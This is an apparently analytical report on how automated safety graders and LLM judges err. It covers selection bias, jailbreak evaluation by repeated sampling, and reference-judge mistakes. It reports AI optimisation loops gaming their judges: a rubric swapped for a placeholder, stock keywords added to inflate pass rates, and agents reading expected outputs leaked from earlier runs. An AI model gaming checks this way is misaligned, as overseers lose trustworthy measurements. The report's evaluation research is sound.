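Teams also select the grader, usually by trying several and keeping the one that agrees most with the reference judge. Suppose a team writes 20 string-matching rules, each with a true agreement of 90%, and tests them on 200 labelled items. By chance alone, each rule's measured agreement has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The best of 20 independent draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning rule will appear to agree with the judge about 94%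 of the time.

A single rule of this quality has a 0.8% chance of reaching 95% on the test. With 20 rules, the chance that at least one does is about 15%. Rules that share most of their phrases make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the winner's measured agreement would be about 93%.

Measured recall is inflated more, because it depends only on the unsafe items. If 20 of the 200 items are unsafe and all 20 rules have a true recall of 70%, the highest measured recall will average about 88%. The remedy is to test the winning rule once on new items. A team that picks a different rule after seeing the result has used the new items for selection too.

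In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes tuning a judge, which rated code quality from 1 to 5, until it matched 80% of the scores on 15 software directories. On the full set of 54 directories, it matched 51.9%. The full set includes the original 15, so the judge matched about 16 of the other 39 scores, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because engineers had scored the first 15 directories and a model had scored the rest.

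The same report describes six rounds of changes to the judge's prompt, all scored on the 54 directories. Four rounds of better definitions and rules brought no improvement. In the sixth, the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that constraints on the output work better than instructions.

The conclusion may be right, and the average error also fell, but the best of the six prompts matched only three more directories than the first. With 54 items, the best of six equally good prompts could easily be that far ahead by chance.

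### A cheaper pipeline that passes its own test

Selection can also hide the damage from a change meant to save money. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe replies 2% of the time, and the proxy catches 80% of them with no false alarms, so the measured unsafe rate is 1.6%. The team tries ten cheaper versions of the pipeline, with smaller models and shorter prompts, and will accept any version whose measured rate is 1.6% or lower.

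Suppose all ten versions double the true unsafe rate to 4%. In nine of them, the replies look much as before, so the proxy still catches 80% of the unsafe ones and reports 3.2%, and the team rejects all nine versions. The tenth uses a model that puts a warning before its harmful content, which lowers the proxy's recall to 40% and the reported rate to 1.6%. The team therefore accepts the version whose unsafe replies the proxy is most likely to miss, and announces that the change doesn't reduce safety.

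A fresh set of prompts would protect against a lucky result, but here the proxy would give 1.6% again. A larger test would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. Large changes in recall are realistic when the target model changes, since in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, adding a refusal caused GPT-4o-mini to misjudge some models' replies far more often than others'.

The team needs a measure that wasn't used in choosing the pipeline and doesn't share the proxy's weaknesses. A second classifier trained on the same labels would probably miss the same replies. If a good reference judge checked 1,000 new replies from each pipeline, it would find about 20 unsafe ones from the old and 40 from the new. The 2,000 verdicts would cost $28 at 1.4 cents each, the price calculated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2. It is hard to justify skipping the check to save $28 when the decision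 affects every user.

### Automated improvement loops

In an automated improvement loop, one model rewrites a prompt, a judge model scores the result, and the software keeps the new version if the score is no worse. The software selects a version at every step, so errors can build up. Wahi ran such loops for several months on contract review, legal compliance and code quality, and recorded eleven kinds of failure.

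In an early version, the optimiser replaced a judge's grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote unstructured text, and when the software found no scores in it, it silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. This lowered the average error against the reference scores from 0.96 to 0.92, so the software promoted the broken prompt. A safety pipeline that counts unreadable verdicts as safe has the same weakness, because an optimiser could lower the unsafe rate by breaking the grader's output format.

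Another loop optimised an agent that had to explain why a contract clause broke the rules. The judge favoured explanations that used certain terms, so the optimiser told the agent to put those terms in a standard introduction to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems. In a third case, a software bug had reversed some of the correct labels. The agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, but this was scored as an error because of the reversed labels, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

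Some agents found the expected outputs in files from earlier runs. One scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test with access to those files and 32 without it. Wahi noticed because passing one faulty test case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation, which no honest agent would do. Wahi now deliberately plants impossible cases like this, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. These cases take little effort to add and catch leaked answers well, but an agent that has only learned which terms raise the judge's score would probably fail them and go unnoticed.

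Wahi's other safeguards include fixed checks that a judge model cannot overrule and test cases kept from the optimiser. The record for the checks shows 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds, but that includes the placeholder prompt, which Wahi says only a human caught. On the largest test, a round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. The hidden gain amounts to two cases, and the same kind of judge graded both sets, so it would also appear if the agent had learned to produce outputs that the judge scores highly. Wahi nevertheless regards the result as good evidence of real improvement.

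All of this comes from one engineer's account of small test sets run on one family of models, and none of the test sets measured safety. It is good evidence that these failures happen, but it can't show how often.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to make the loop safer by giving the optimiser true outcomes to learn from. Their judge reads a record of an AI agent's work, such as changing a flight booking, and decides whether the agent succeeded. Judges often pass a failed run because the agent confidently reports success, much as a safety grader might miss an unsafe response that opens politely. The optimiser rewrote the judge's rubric using runs whose real outcome was known from the database. Quinn and colleagues then tested the rewritten rubric on 62 new runs, 52 of which were failures.

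| Judge | Successes passed (of 10) | Failures passed (of 52) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 2 | 9 | 72.6% |
| Optimised rubric | 2 | 6 | 77.4% |
| Always answers "failed" | 0 | 0 | 83.9% |

The optimised rubric passed a third fewer failures than the generic one, though Quinn and colleagues describe the drop as "roughly half". They acknowledge that the difference in accuracy is not statistically significant (p = 0.248), but present the drop in wrongly passed failures as the main result. Both differences come from the same three runs, so the drop is no better established than the difference in accuracy. On a shopping benchmark, the optimised rubric passed 22 of 47 failures and the generic one passed 23.

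Neither rubric would be much use for selecting runs. About 16% of the 62 runs were successes, compared with 18% of the runs that the judge passed using the generic rubric and 25% (two of eight) of those it passed using the optimised one. A team that trained its next agent only on the passed runs would train it mostly on failures. Reducing the number of failures that the judge passes is a sensible aim, but an optimiser with no other aim could do best by rejecting every run.

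## Repeated sampling and search in red-teaming

In red-teaming, evaluators try to get harmful output from a model. In many attacks, they try each request hundreds or thousands of times, and they usually count the request as a success if the grader flags any response. This makes sense for real failures, because an attacker needs only one working answer. But one false alarm is enough for an attack to count as successful even when every response was safe.

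### How a small error grows

Suppose a grader wrongly flags a share e of safe responses, and a model gives N responses to a request, all of them safe. The grader passes each response with probability 1 − e. If its errors are independent, it passes all N with probability (1 − e)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

In the table, e averages 0.1%. In the third column, the grader is equally likely to make an error on any request. In the last column, all its errors fall on one tenth of the requests, where it wrongly flags 1% of responses.

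| Responses per request | Average false alarms per request | False successes, errors spread evenly | False successes, errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 | nearly 100% | 10% |

Concentrating false alarms on some requests limits how much they inflate the ASR, because more sampling never produces a false alarm on the other requests. However, the affected requests look thoroughly broken, with about 100 flagged responses each at N = 10,000. Errors do cluster in practice. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that on the 20 requests hardest to jailbreak, a judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses, and only 2 of 97 hand-labelled responses that it alone had flagged were harmful.

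Misses matter much less in repeated sampling than in measuring an unsafe rate. The proxy in the earlier worked example caught 40% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe ones. If a model gave ten harmful responses to a request, this proxy would catch at least one of them 99% of the time, provided its misses were independent. But with 1,000 responses per request, it would also report a successful attack on 86% of the requests that the model always handled safely. So a grader whose low recall makes it poor at measuring an unsafe rate can fail in repeated sampling because of its false positives, even though its specificity of 99.8% looked excellent.

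An ordinary validation set is too small to rule this out. If a grader flags none of 1,000 safe responses, its false positive rate could still plausibly be 0.3%. At that rate, 1,000 samples per request would produce at least one false success on 95% of safe requests.

### A hundred answers to the same request

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tests repeated sampling by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, first once and then 100 times each, and grading the results in several ways.

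| Grader | Success with one response | Success with 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual check | – | about 42% |

All three automated graders rated the model perfectly safe when it answered once. The manual check suggests that much of the later increase in unsafe ratings was real, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. The rest was grading error, including some incoherent responses that contained words from the request.

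A fairly low error rate could produce the keyword rule's jump from 0% to 100%. With one response for each of 50 requests, a rule that wrongly flags 4% of responses has about a one in eight chance of flagging none. With 100 responses per request, it would flag at least one response for 98% of the requests.

The number of attempts also affects comparisons between attacks. Against Vicuna, an attack based on fictional scenarios succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, while a rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five responses per request, the fictional scenarios succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. This change also reduced the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal. Still, an attack with more attempts has more chances of both a real success and a false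 alarm, so a fair baseline would send the unmodified request the same number of times.

### An audit of judges under attack

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) report the largest human check of this problem in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They used 100 requests from HarmBench to attack four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen 3 32B. The attacks were plain repeated requests, a search for text to add to the request, a judge-guided version of that search, a sampling attack with up to 10,000 attempts per request, and an attack in which a second model rewrites the request.

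A fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge graded all the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. They rated each from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 and above as harmful. The research team labelled 2,370 responses, while hired workers labelled the other 4,272. The team reviewed 90 of the workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

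Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. Their main comparison used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Three of the judges scored 51%, 54% and 59%.

Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target model. On plain repeated requests, the HarmBench classifier judged 45% of Llama's responses correctly and 58% of the larger Gemma's. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, also found large differences between target models. Agreement between its GPT judge and human raters was especially low on DeepSeek and Qwen3 responses, and two newer judges differed by about 30% in the attack success rates they reported for models from those families.

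Changing the judges' thresholds didn't help much. On Llama's responses, JailJudge's AUC (0.5 is chance) was highest, at 0.64, for the search without a judge and lowest, at 0.48, for the search guided by a judge. This fits the Goodhart effects described earlier, although it is only one judge's result on one model.

The errors also changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, the sampling attack had the highest ASR, but it fell to last place when Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision. This adjustment corrects for false alarms but not for misses. They also found that responses didn't consistently become more harmful as the search attacks progressed. The searches may mostly stop the model from refusing, without making its answers more harmful.

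### The effect of labelling only flagged responses

Labelling only the responses that StrongREJECT flagged saved a lot of work, since most attack attempts end in a refusal, and it is a sensible way to measure StrongREJECT's precision. But it makes the other judges' accuracy hard to interpret, because they were not tested on the safe responses that StrongREJECT correctly passed.

An exact copy of StrongREJECT would flag every response in the sample, including the harmless half, so its accuracy on the sample would be 50% even if it classified 99% of all responses correctly.

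A less extreme example shows how much overlapping errors matter. Suppose 500 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and two judges each catch 450 of them and wrongly flag 475 harmless ones, so both are about 95% accurate. The table shows the second judge's accuracy on a balanced sample of the responses that the first one flagged.

| Second judge's errors | Accuracy on all responses | Accuracy on the balanced sample |
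|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first judge's | 95% | 92.5% |
| Mostly the same | 95% | 58% |
| Identical | 95% | 50% |

In the middle row, the second judge repeats 380 of the first judge's 475 false alarms and catches 436 of the 450 harmful responses that the first judge caught. Its 58% is within the range that Schwinn and colleagues found, so their results are compatible with judges that are quite accurate overall but tend to misclassify the same responses as StrongREJECT. This kind of selection also lowers AUC, because the only safe responses left in the sample are those that a similar judge has already flagged as harmful.

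The study can therefore be consistent with much better results elsewhere. Mu found that the same HarmBench classifier was 88.3% accurate on jailbreak responses that no judge had selected. Easy refusals probably raised that figure, but they can't fully explain the better results, because the StrongREJECT rubric did no worse on Mu's refusal-free set. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red-teamers labelled a stratified sample of 600 jailbreak attempts and agreed with a set of three automated evaluators on 89.0%. The red-teamers later re-examined only their disagreements with the evaluators, which could raise agreement but not lower it.

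The claim that safety judges are generally no better than a coin flip therefore goes beyond the evidence. All four judges in the test are also old, and none is a prompted frontier model. The results better support a warning about flagged responses, which alone determine the ASR when one flag counts as a success. A team that used one of these four judges to check StrongREJECT's flags would have learned very little.

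The study also can't measure misses, because nobody labelled the stories that StrongREJECT passed. If some of an attack's passed stories were harmful, the attack would look weaker than it was, so the corrected ranking of attacks could still be wrong.

Misses can outnumber false alarms, as they did in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026). One annotator labelled 618 responses without seeing the automated verdicts and called 494 of them breaches, compared with 402 for the graders. Measured against this annotator, the graders had 85% precision but only 69% recall. For one search attack, using the annotator's labels where available raised the measured attack success rate by up to six percentage points, depending on the safeguard. The main grader had given conflicting verdicts or abstained on most of the 618 responses, so recall on ordinary responses was probably higher.

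### Inconsistent counts

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports some numbers inconsistently. It gives the total number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another, and its two groups of labels add up to 6,642. It also gives the number of attacks as four in one place and five in another, and it describes five.

A more important conflict is that the paper reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages are probably swapped. The paper also reports that the number of responses falls with each step from score 1 to score 5, so scores 3 to 5 can't account for more than 60% of them.

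If the counts are right, only 22% of the flagged responses were harmful, which is far from the "relatively balanced" split that the paper describes. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Schwinn, found that 54% to 59% of 400 responses flagged by StrongREJECT were harmful. The difference may come from the mix of attacks, especially if the later study includes many responses from the 10,000-attempt attack. A team should check some of its own flagged responses before using either figure to correct its results.

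### Judges that are wrong together

An obvious remedy is to use several judges and trust them when they agree. Schwinn and colleagues tested this with a score for how far the judges agree on a response. If p is the share of judges that call the response harmful, the score is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, a unanimous verdict gets an agreement score of 1, a three-to-one split gets 0.19, and an even split gets 0. A request's average agreement score did not reliably predict the judges' accuracy. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous but usually wrong. The average of their numerical scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

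The errors overlapped across judges built by different teams. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, the accuracy of the three judges mentioned above fell to 17–30%. If their errors had been independent, it would have stayed at 51–59%.

For 971 responses, or 35% of the balanced sample, at most one of the four judges was right. With four independent judges that were each 55% accurate, this would happen for only about 24% of responses. The errors probably overlap partly because of how the sample was built. Judges that flag most of its responses will be right together on the harmful half and wrong together on the harmless half. This makes the sample a severe test of a panel, but a panel faces the same situation when it has to check another judge's flags.

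Running the same grader several times can help identify doubtful verdicts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, the main grader judged each response five times. The annotator agreed with 79% of a sample of its unanimous verdicts, compared with 56% of the split ones. However, about a fifth of the sampled unanimous verdicts were still wrong by the annotator's standard.

Giving each judge a different task might reduce shared errors. The ensemble in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has separate stages for detecting refusals, decoding disguised text and scoring how far a response legitimises or enables harm. The developers calibrated it on 859 human-labelled responses from 12 systems and 10 attacks, or about seven for each combination. They later added two attacks that this set doesn't cover. If accuracy varies as much between combinations as it did for Schwinn and colleagues,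 seven responses are far too few to detect a failure on one combination. All but 40 of the responses were labelled by only one reviewer each.

### Waiting for several flags

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 54% chance of being correct, independently of the others, four flags give a 96% chance that at least one response is harmful. If each flag has only a 22% chance of being correct, it takes 13 flags to reach the same level.

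Beyer and colleagues argue on similar grounds that false alarms often affect repeated sampling less than single responses. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, correcting for false alarms lowered the ASR from 96% to 95% with 50 responses per request, but from 71% to 57% with one. The single-response correction doesn't match the paper's method, which would multiply 71% by the stated precision of 59% to give 42%. The reported 57% implies a precision of about 80%, as do the other single-response rates. Using the stated precision would widen the gap in favour of repeated sampling.

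The argument assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster on certain requests, several flags are much weaker evidence of harm. On the hardest requests in Biroli's audit, only 2% of flags were correct. At that rate, 13 flags on a request give only a 23% chance that any of the responses is harmful.

A fixed number of flags also becomes easier to reach as sampling increases. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and 10,000 responses per request, a model that never gives a harmful response has a 97% chance of collecting at least five flags. Raising the required number in proportion to the samples would fix this, but it would also exclude a request on which the model gave one real bomb recipe in 10,000 attempts. Finding such rare failures is a major reason to sample so heavily.

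A better use of several flagged responses is to read them. For each request, a person or a stronger judge can check them one at a time and stop at the first harmful one. With 100 requests, 10,000 responses each and a 0.1% false positive rate, the checks would cover about 1,000 false alarms. At 1.4 cents per verdict, the earlier estimate for Claude Fable 5.2, checking those would cost about $14. The stronger judge could still share some of the cheap one's errors, so a person should also read the confirmed successes that decide a result.

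### Benchmarks of easy and hard cases

Schwinn and colleagues also offer two datasets. One of them, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 of their 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate. This raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the paper's text or 53% according to a caption.

Part of the gain is luck, as it is when a team picks the best of several graders on one test set. Even if all 100 requests were equally hard to judge, picking the best 41 would appear to raise accuracy by roughly three to nine points, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap and how many labels each request has. The requests seem to differ in difficulty, since the pattern held across attacks and target models. But at 70% accuracy, three in ten verdicts on a balanced sample are still wrong.

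The requests the benchmark leaves out are a bigger concern. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence, and warn that evaluations may already favour harms that are easy to classify. Choosing requests by judge accuracy builds that preference into the benchmark. A model could become much better at writing propaganda without any change in its ReliableBench score. The benchmark is reasonable for comparing two attacks on the same narrow set of harms, but a release decision also needs results on the other 59 requests, with human labels if no judge can grade them.

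The other dataset, JudgeStressTest, contains the 971 responses that at most one judge classified correctly. It is useful for testing new judges, because a judge that does well on it must avoid many of the errors the older judges share. But it can't test whether a judge catches what StrongREJECT misses, because StrongREJECT flagged every response in it.

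## Errors in the expensive judge

When a proxy disagrees with its reference judge, the judge may be wrong, and such errors can make a good proxy look bad.

Suppose a proxy grades 10,000 responses perfectly and flags the 100 that are unsafe. The reference judge catches 90 of those and also flags 99 of the 9,900 safe responses. A team that treats the judge's 189 flags as the truth will measure the proxy's recall as 48%, because the proxy flagged only 90 of them. Another proxy that copied the judge, mistakes included, would score 100% recall while flagging nearly twice as many responses as are actually unsafe.

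### Three causes of disagreement

The judge may have made a mistake. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's Moderation classifier received the response without the request and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, although refusing to explain bomb-making isn't harmful under any sensible definition.

The graders may also use different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and a prompted GPT-4o treated it as parody.

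Finally, the item may be ambiguous even to people. If a chatbot jokes that accountants alphabetise their spice racks for fun, careful raters could disagree about whether the joke is demeaning. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) include demeaning language and physical threats among the subjects on which more than one rating can be correct, depending on how the rater reads the instructions.

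A more accurate judge helps only with the first cause. The team has to address the second by choosing a definition, and the third by accepting that some items have no single right label.

Wan and colleagues also show how these causes can mix. Their human labels gave the GCG attack similar success rates on Llama-2 (4.2%) and Llama-3 (5.0%). The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9% for Llama-3), while OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5% for Llama-2). The HarmBench classifier mostly missed Llama-3's answers to misinformation requests, perhaps because it counts only unambiguous cases. OpenAI Moderation's gap came largely from flagging refusals. Only that gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so anyone relying on significance would have accepted the result that came from errors.

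### Grader errors in the OpenAI–Anthropic evaluation

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. One of OpenAI's tests, based on StrongREJECT, used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 jailbreak variations of each. On that test, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reviewing many of the errors by hand, OpenAI (2025) attributed most of the gap to the automated grader.

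The grader often missed refusals that weren't blunt. In one prompt, a landlord who disliked babies, old people and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. Sonnet 4 refused to help with discrimination, and the grader scored this as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful screening criteria and told the landlord to apply them to everyone, and the grader scored this as a failure. Errors like this affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models, so they changed the comparison between models as well as the individual scores.

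The choice of metric probably made this worse. OpenAI reported how well each model resisted the 10% of attempts that the grader scored as most harmful, which is 120 of the 1,200 attempts per model. Twelve false alarms, or 1% of all attempts, could therefore lower a model's score by ten percentage points.

OpenAI's explanation is credible, partly because it favours a competitor's models. But OpenAI doesn't say how many errors it found, and a review of apparent failures misses harmful responses that the grader passed. The errors mattered only for the close comparison, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still clearly easier to jailbreak.

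Some of the remaining failures depend on the definition of harm. When a jailbreak put a question about promoting racism in the past tense, both Claude models described historical tactics such as segregation laws and propaganda. OpenAI counts this as a failure, but a history teacher might find the answer unobjectionable. In another OpenAI test, the models had to speak only in poems, but all of them gave direct advice when a user described a medical emergency. They failed the test as written, though OpenAI rightly regards this as good behaviour.

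A model's style had misled graders before. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, cite an earlier jailbreaking study in which a rule and a GPT-4 judge both frequently misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also argue that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until someone defines what counts as a successful attack.

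### A frontier judge with the same misconception

A strong judge can also fail because it can't do the task it is judging. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, the September 2026 coding study mentioned earlier, a search kept the Python functions that got the best scores from visible tests and a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests then checked whether the functions worked.

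On a task about merging time intervals, the search produced 96 functions in each of two runs, and 90 and 93 of them scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The winning function wrongly merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the interval from 3 to 4, although the two don't touch. Opus, the judge, cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. It made similar mistakes when writing the function itself. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, only 4 of 96 functions scored highly but failed the tests.

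The study also tested commit-first judging, a defence in which the judge solves the task before seeing any candidates and then compares them with its own solution. The table gives the number of high-scoring failures among 96 functions in each run with Opus as the judge.

| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

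Commit-first judging worked on the first task because Opus committed to a correct solution. But Opus solved that task in only one of three separate attempts, so the success may have been partly luck. On the second task, commit-first judging made the results worse because Opus's own solution accepted badly formatted durations, and the search could score well by making the same mistake.

The study used only four small tasks, and two of them showed no effect because the model writing the code solved them from the start. The evidence that the smaller judge did better comes from a single run on one task. This is enough to show that a more expensive judge can be worse on a particular task, but not that smaller judges are generally safer.

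Commit-first judging doesn't suit most safety verdicts, because there is no single correct answer to commit to, but testing the judge's own knowledge is still useful. Before asking a judge whether the code in a response would run, for example, a team can check whether the judge can write or debug similar code. Human raters are also limited by what they know. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who can program may be able to assess a code snippet but still accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country.

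### Judges that keep their own definition

A judge may not use a definition written into its prompt. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a safety policy that covered five kinds of harm and allowed neutral information about them. They then gave the judges two altered versions of the policy. One version made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made even neutral information unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm.

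The new policies required changes to more than 15% of the verdicts on requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Removing the original policy hardly affected their accuracy. The judges apparently relied on what they had learned about safety in training, which happened to be close to the original policy.

They could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with that training. Most scored above 95% on texts about sports and other topics under a policy where only ball sports were unsafe. They also changed their verdicts more than twice as often under the two altered policies when the labels were "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe".

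Neutral labels are worth trying but aren't a reliable fix. They raised average accuracy in eight of ten comparisons across the two altered policies and several datasets. In one of the other two, accuracy fell from 68% to 49%, about the same as guessing.

The type of policy change may explain why these results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that small judges changed many of their verdicts when a lenient policy replaced a strict one. That switch relaxed the threshold for a violation, whereas Alloula and colleagues tightened it in one policy and changed which subjects counted as harmful in the other. Judges may adjust more readily to a relaxed threshold than to either of those changes.

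This matters most for a team with an unusual policy. A sexual-health chatbot, for example, has to discuss subjects that a general-purpose chatbot might avoid. A proxy trained on the team's human labels could follow that policy better than a frontier judge, and the resulting disagreements would look like proxy errors.

Using several judges doesn't settle the definition. In May 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six judges about six properties of each response. The table shows the judges' agreement on English responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

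| Criterion | Overtly harmful requests | Requests for regulated advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Is it safe? | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Agreement was highest on whether a response refused an overtly harmful request, which a judge can usually tell from the wording. It was much lower on whether advice was safe, partly because Claude Haiku 4.5 used a different definition of unsafe, one that included any advice from a language model on regulated subjects.

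The study also found what looks like a plain error by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated one response safe in English but rated its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings. Unless the translation changed the meaning, one of those verdicts is wrong. Gemini was generally better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out, which is a problem when a response must include a warning to count as safe.

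### Items that divide human raters

Human labels can help separate errors from differences in definition, but a single label can hide disagreement among raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating the median or average of conflicting ratings as the one correct answer.

One study of software ratings included 400 notes in which programmers described changes to their code. Six people rated each note from 0 to 4 on two criteria. On one of these, how well the note described what had changed, all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the notes. Across the two criteria, 45% to 50% of the notes received scores at least two points apart. Raters may disagree less about safety, since many responses are plain refusals, but they are likely to disagree on borderline cases.

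To set a human baseline for the judges, He and colleagues compared each human rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. The best judges from the original studies did worse than this baseline overall. Replacing them with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8 brought no consistent improvement.

The judges sometimes appeared to beat humans on the most disputed items, partly because of how those items were chosen. Selecting items on which raters disagree automatically lowers the raters' measured agreement with one another. On disputed summaries of code, a human put in the judge's place appeared to have the same advantage. A team should therefore be wary of claims that a judge is "better than human" on hard cases, and should report how often one rater matches the others on those cases.

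### How Anthropic validated Bloom's judge

Anthropic's tool Bloom generates test conversations to measure a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage or flattery. A judge model rates each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. To validate the judge, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second at 0.75. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two raters rank the same items.

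With only 40 transcripts, both figures are imprecise. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r from n items comes from the transformation

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

whose standard error for a Spearman correlation is about √((1 + r²/2)/(n − 3)). For Opus, z is 1.29 and the standard error is 0.19. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for z of 0.92 to 1.67. Converting back gives these intervals:

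| Judge | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.87 |

The intervals overlap, but both models scored the same transcripts, so a paired comparison might still show that Opus was better. About 150 transcripts would narrow the interval for Opus to roughly 0.80 to 0.90.

The figures may also be too high for two reasons that the calculation leaves out. Opus was the best of 11 candidates, so chance probably helped it a little. Gupta and colleagues had refined the prompts by studying the failures of these two models, and they acknowledge that this probably contributed to the ranking.

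A high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate rate either. Bloom usually counts a behaviour as present when the score is 7 or higher. If a judge scored every transcript two points higher than a human did, their scores would correlate perfectly, but every transcript the human scored 5 or 6 would wrongly count as showing the behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping the scores into low, medium and high. Opus and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. The few large disagreements involved technical transcripts or different interpretations of borderline behaviour, and showed no systematic pattern. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, so the test could easily have missed a weakness in recognising one of them.

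### What a usable reference needs

The first requirement is a written definition of harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. The definition should say whether compliance is enough or the response must also be capable of causing harm. Wan and colleagues let this depend on the request. They counted a response about weapons or hacking as harmful if it gave steps, even ones that wouldn't work, but they counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly cause harm.

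The definition also needs a cut-off if the judge gives scores. From the same 1-to-5 scores, Wan and colleagues got an attack success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above as successes, but 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

Next, people should label a sample using that definition, ideally with several raters per item and a record of each rater's relevant expertise. Keeping the individual labels lets the team see which items are disputed. If the policy is unusual, the sample should include cases where it differs from common safety rules, because agreement on other cases can't show whether the judge is following the policy or the common rules.

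The team should also run the judge several times on the same items. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, pairs of identical runs of GPT-5.6 Sol gave different verdicts 6.3% of the time. Even a proxy that always gave GPT-5.6 Sol's most common verdict would disagree with a single run on about 3% to 6% of such items. Many of the test items were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure may be lower on ordinary responses. Repeated runs don't detect errors that the judge makes every time. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its Bloom scores, but it could still have been making the same mistakes in each run.

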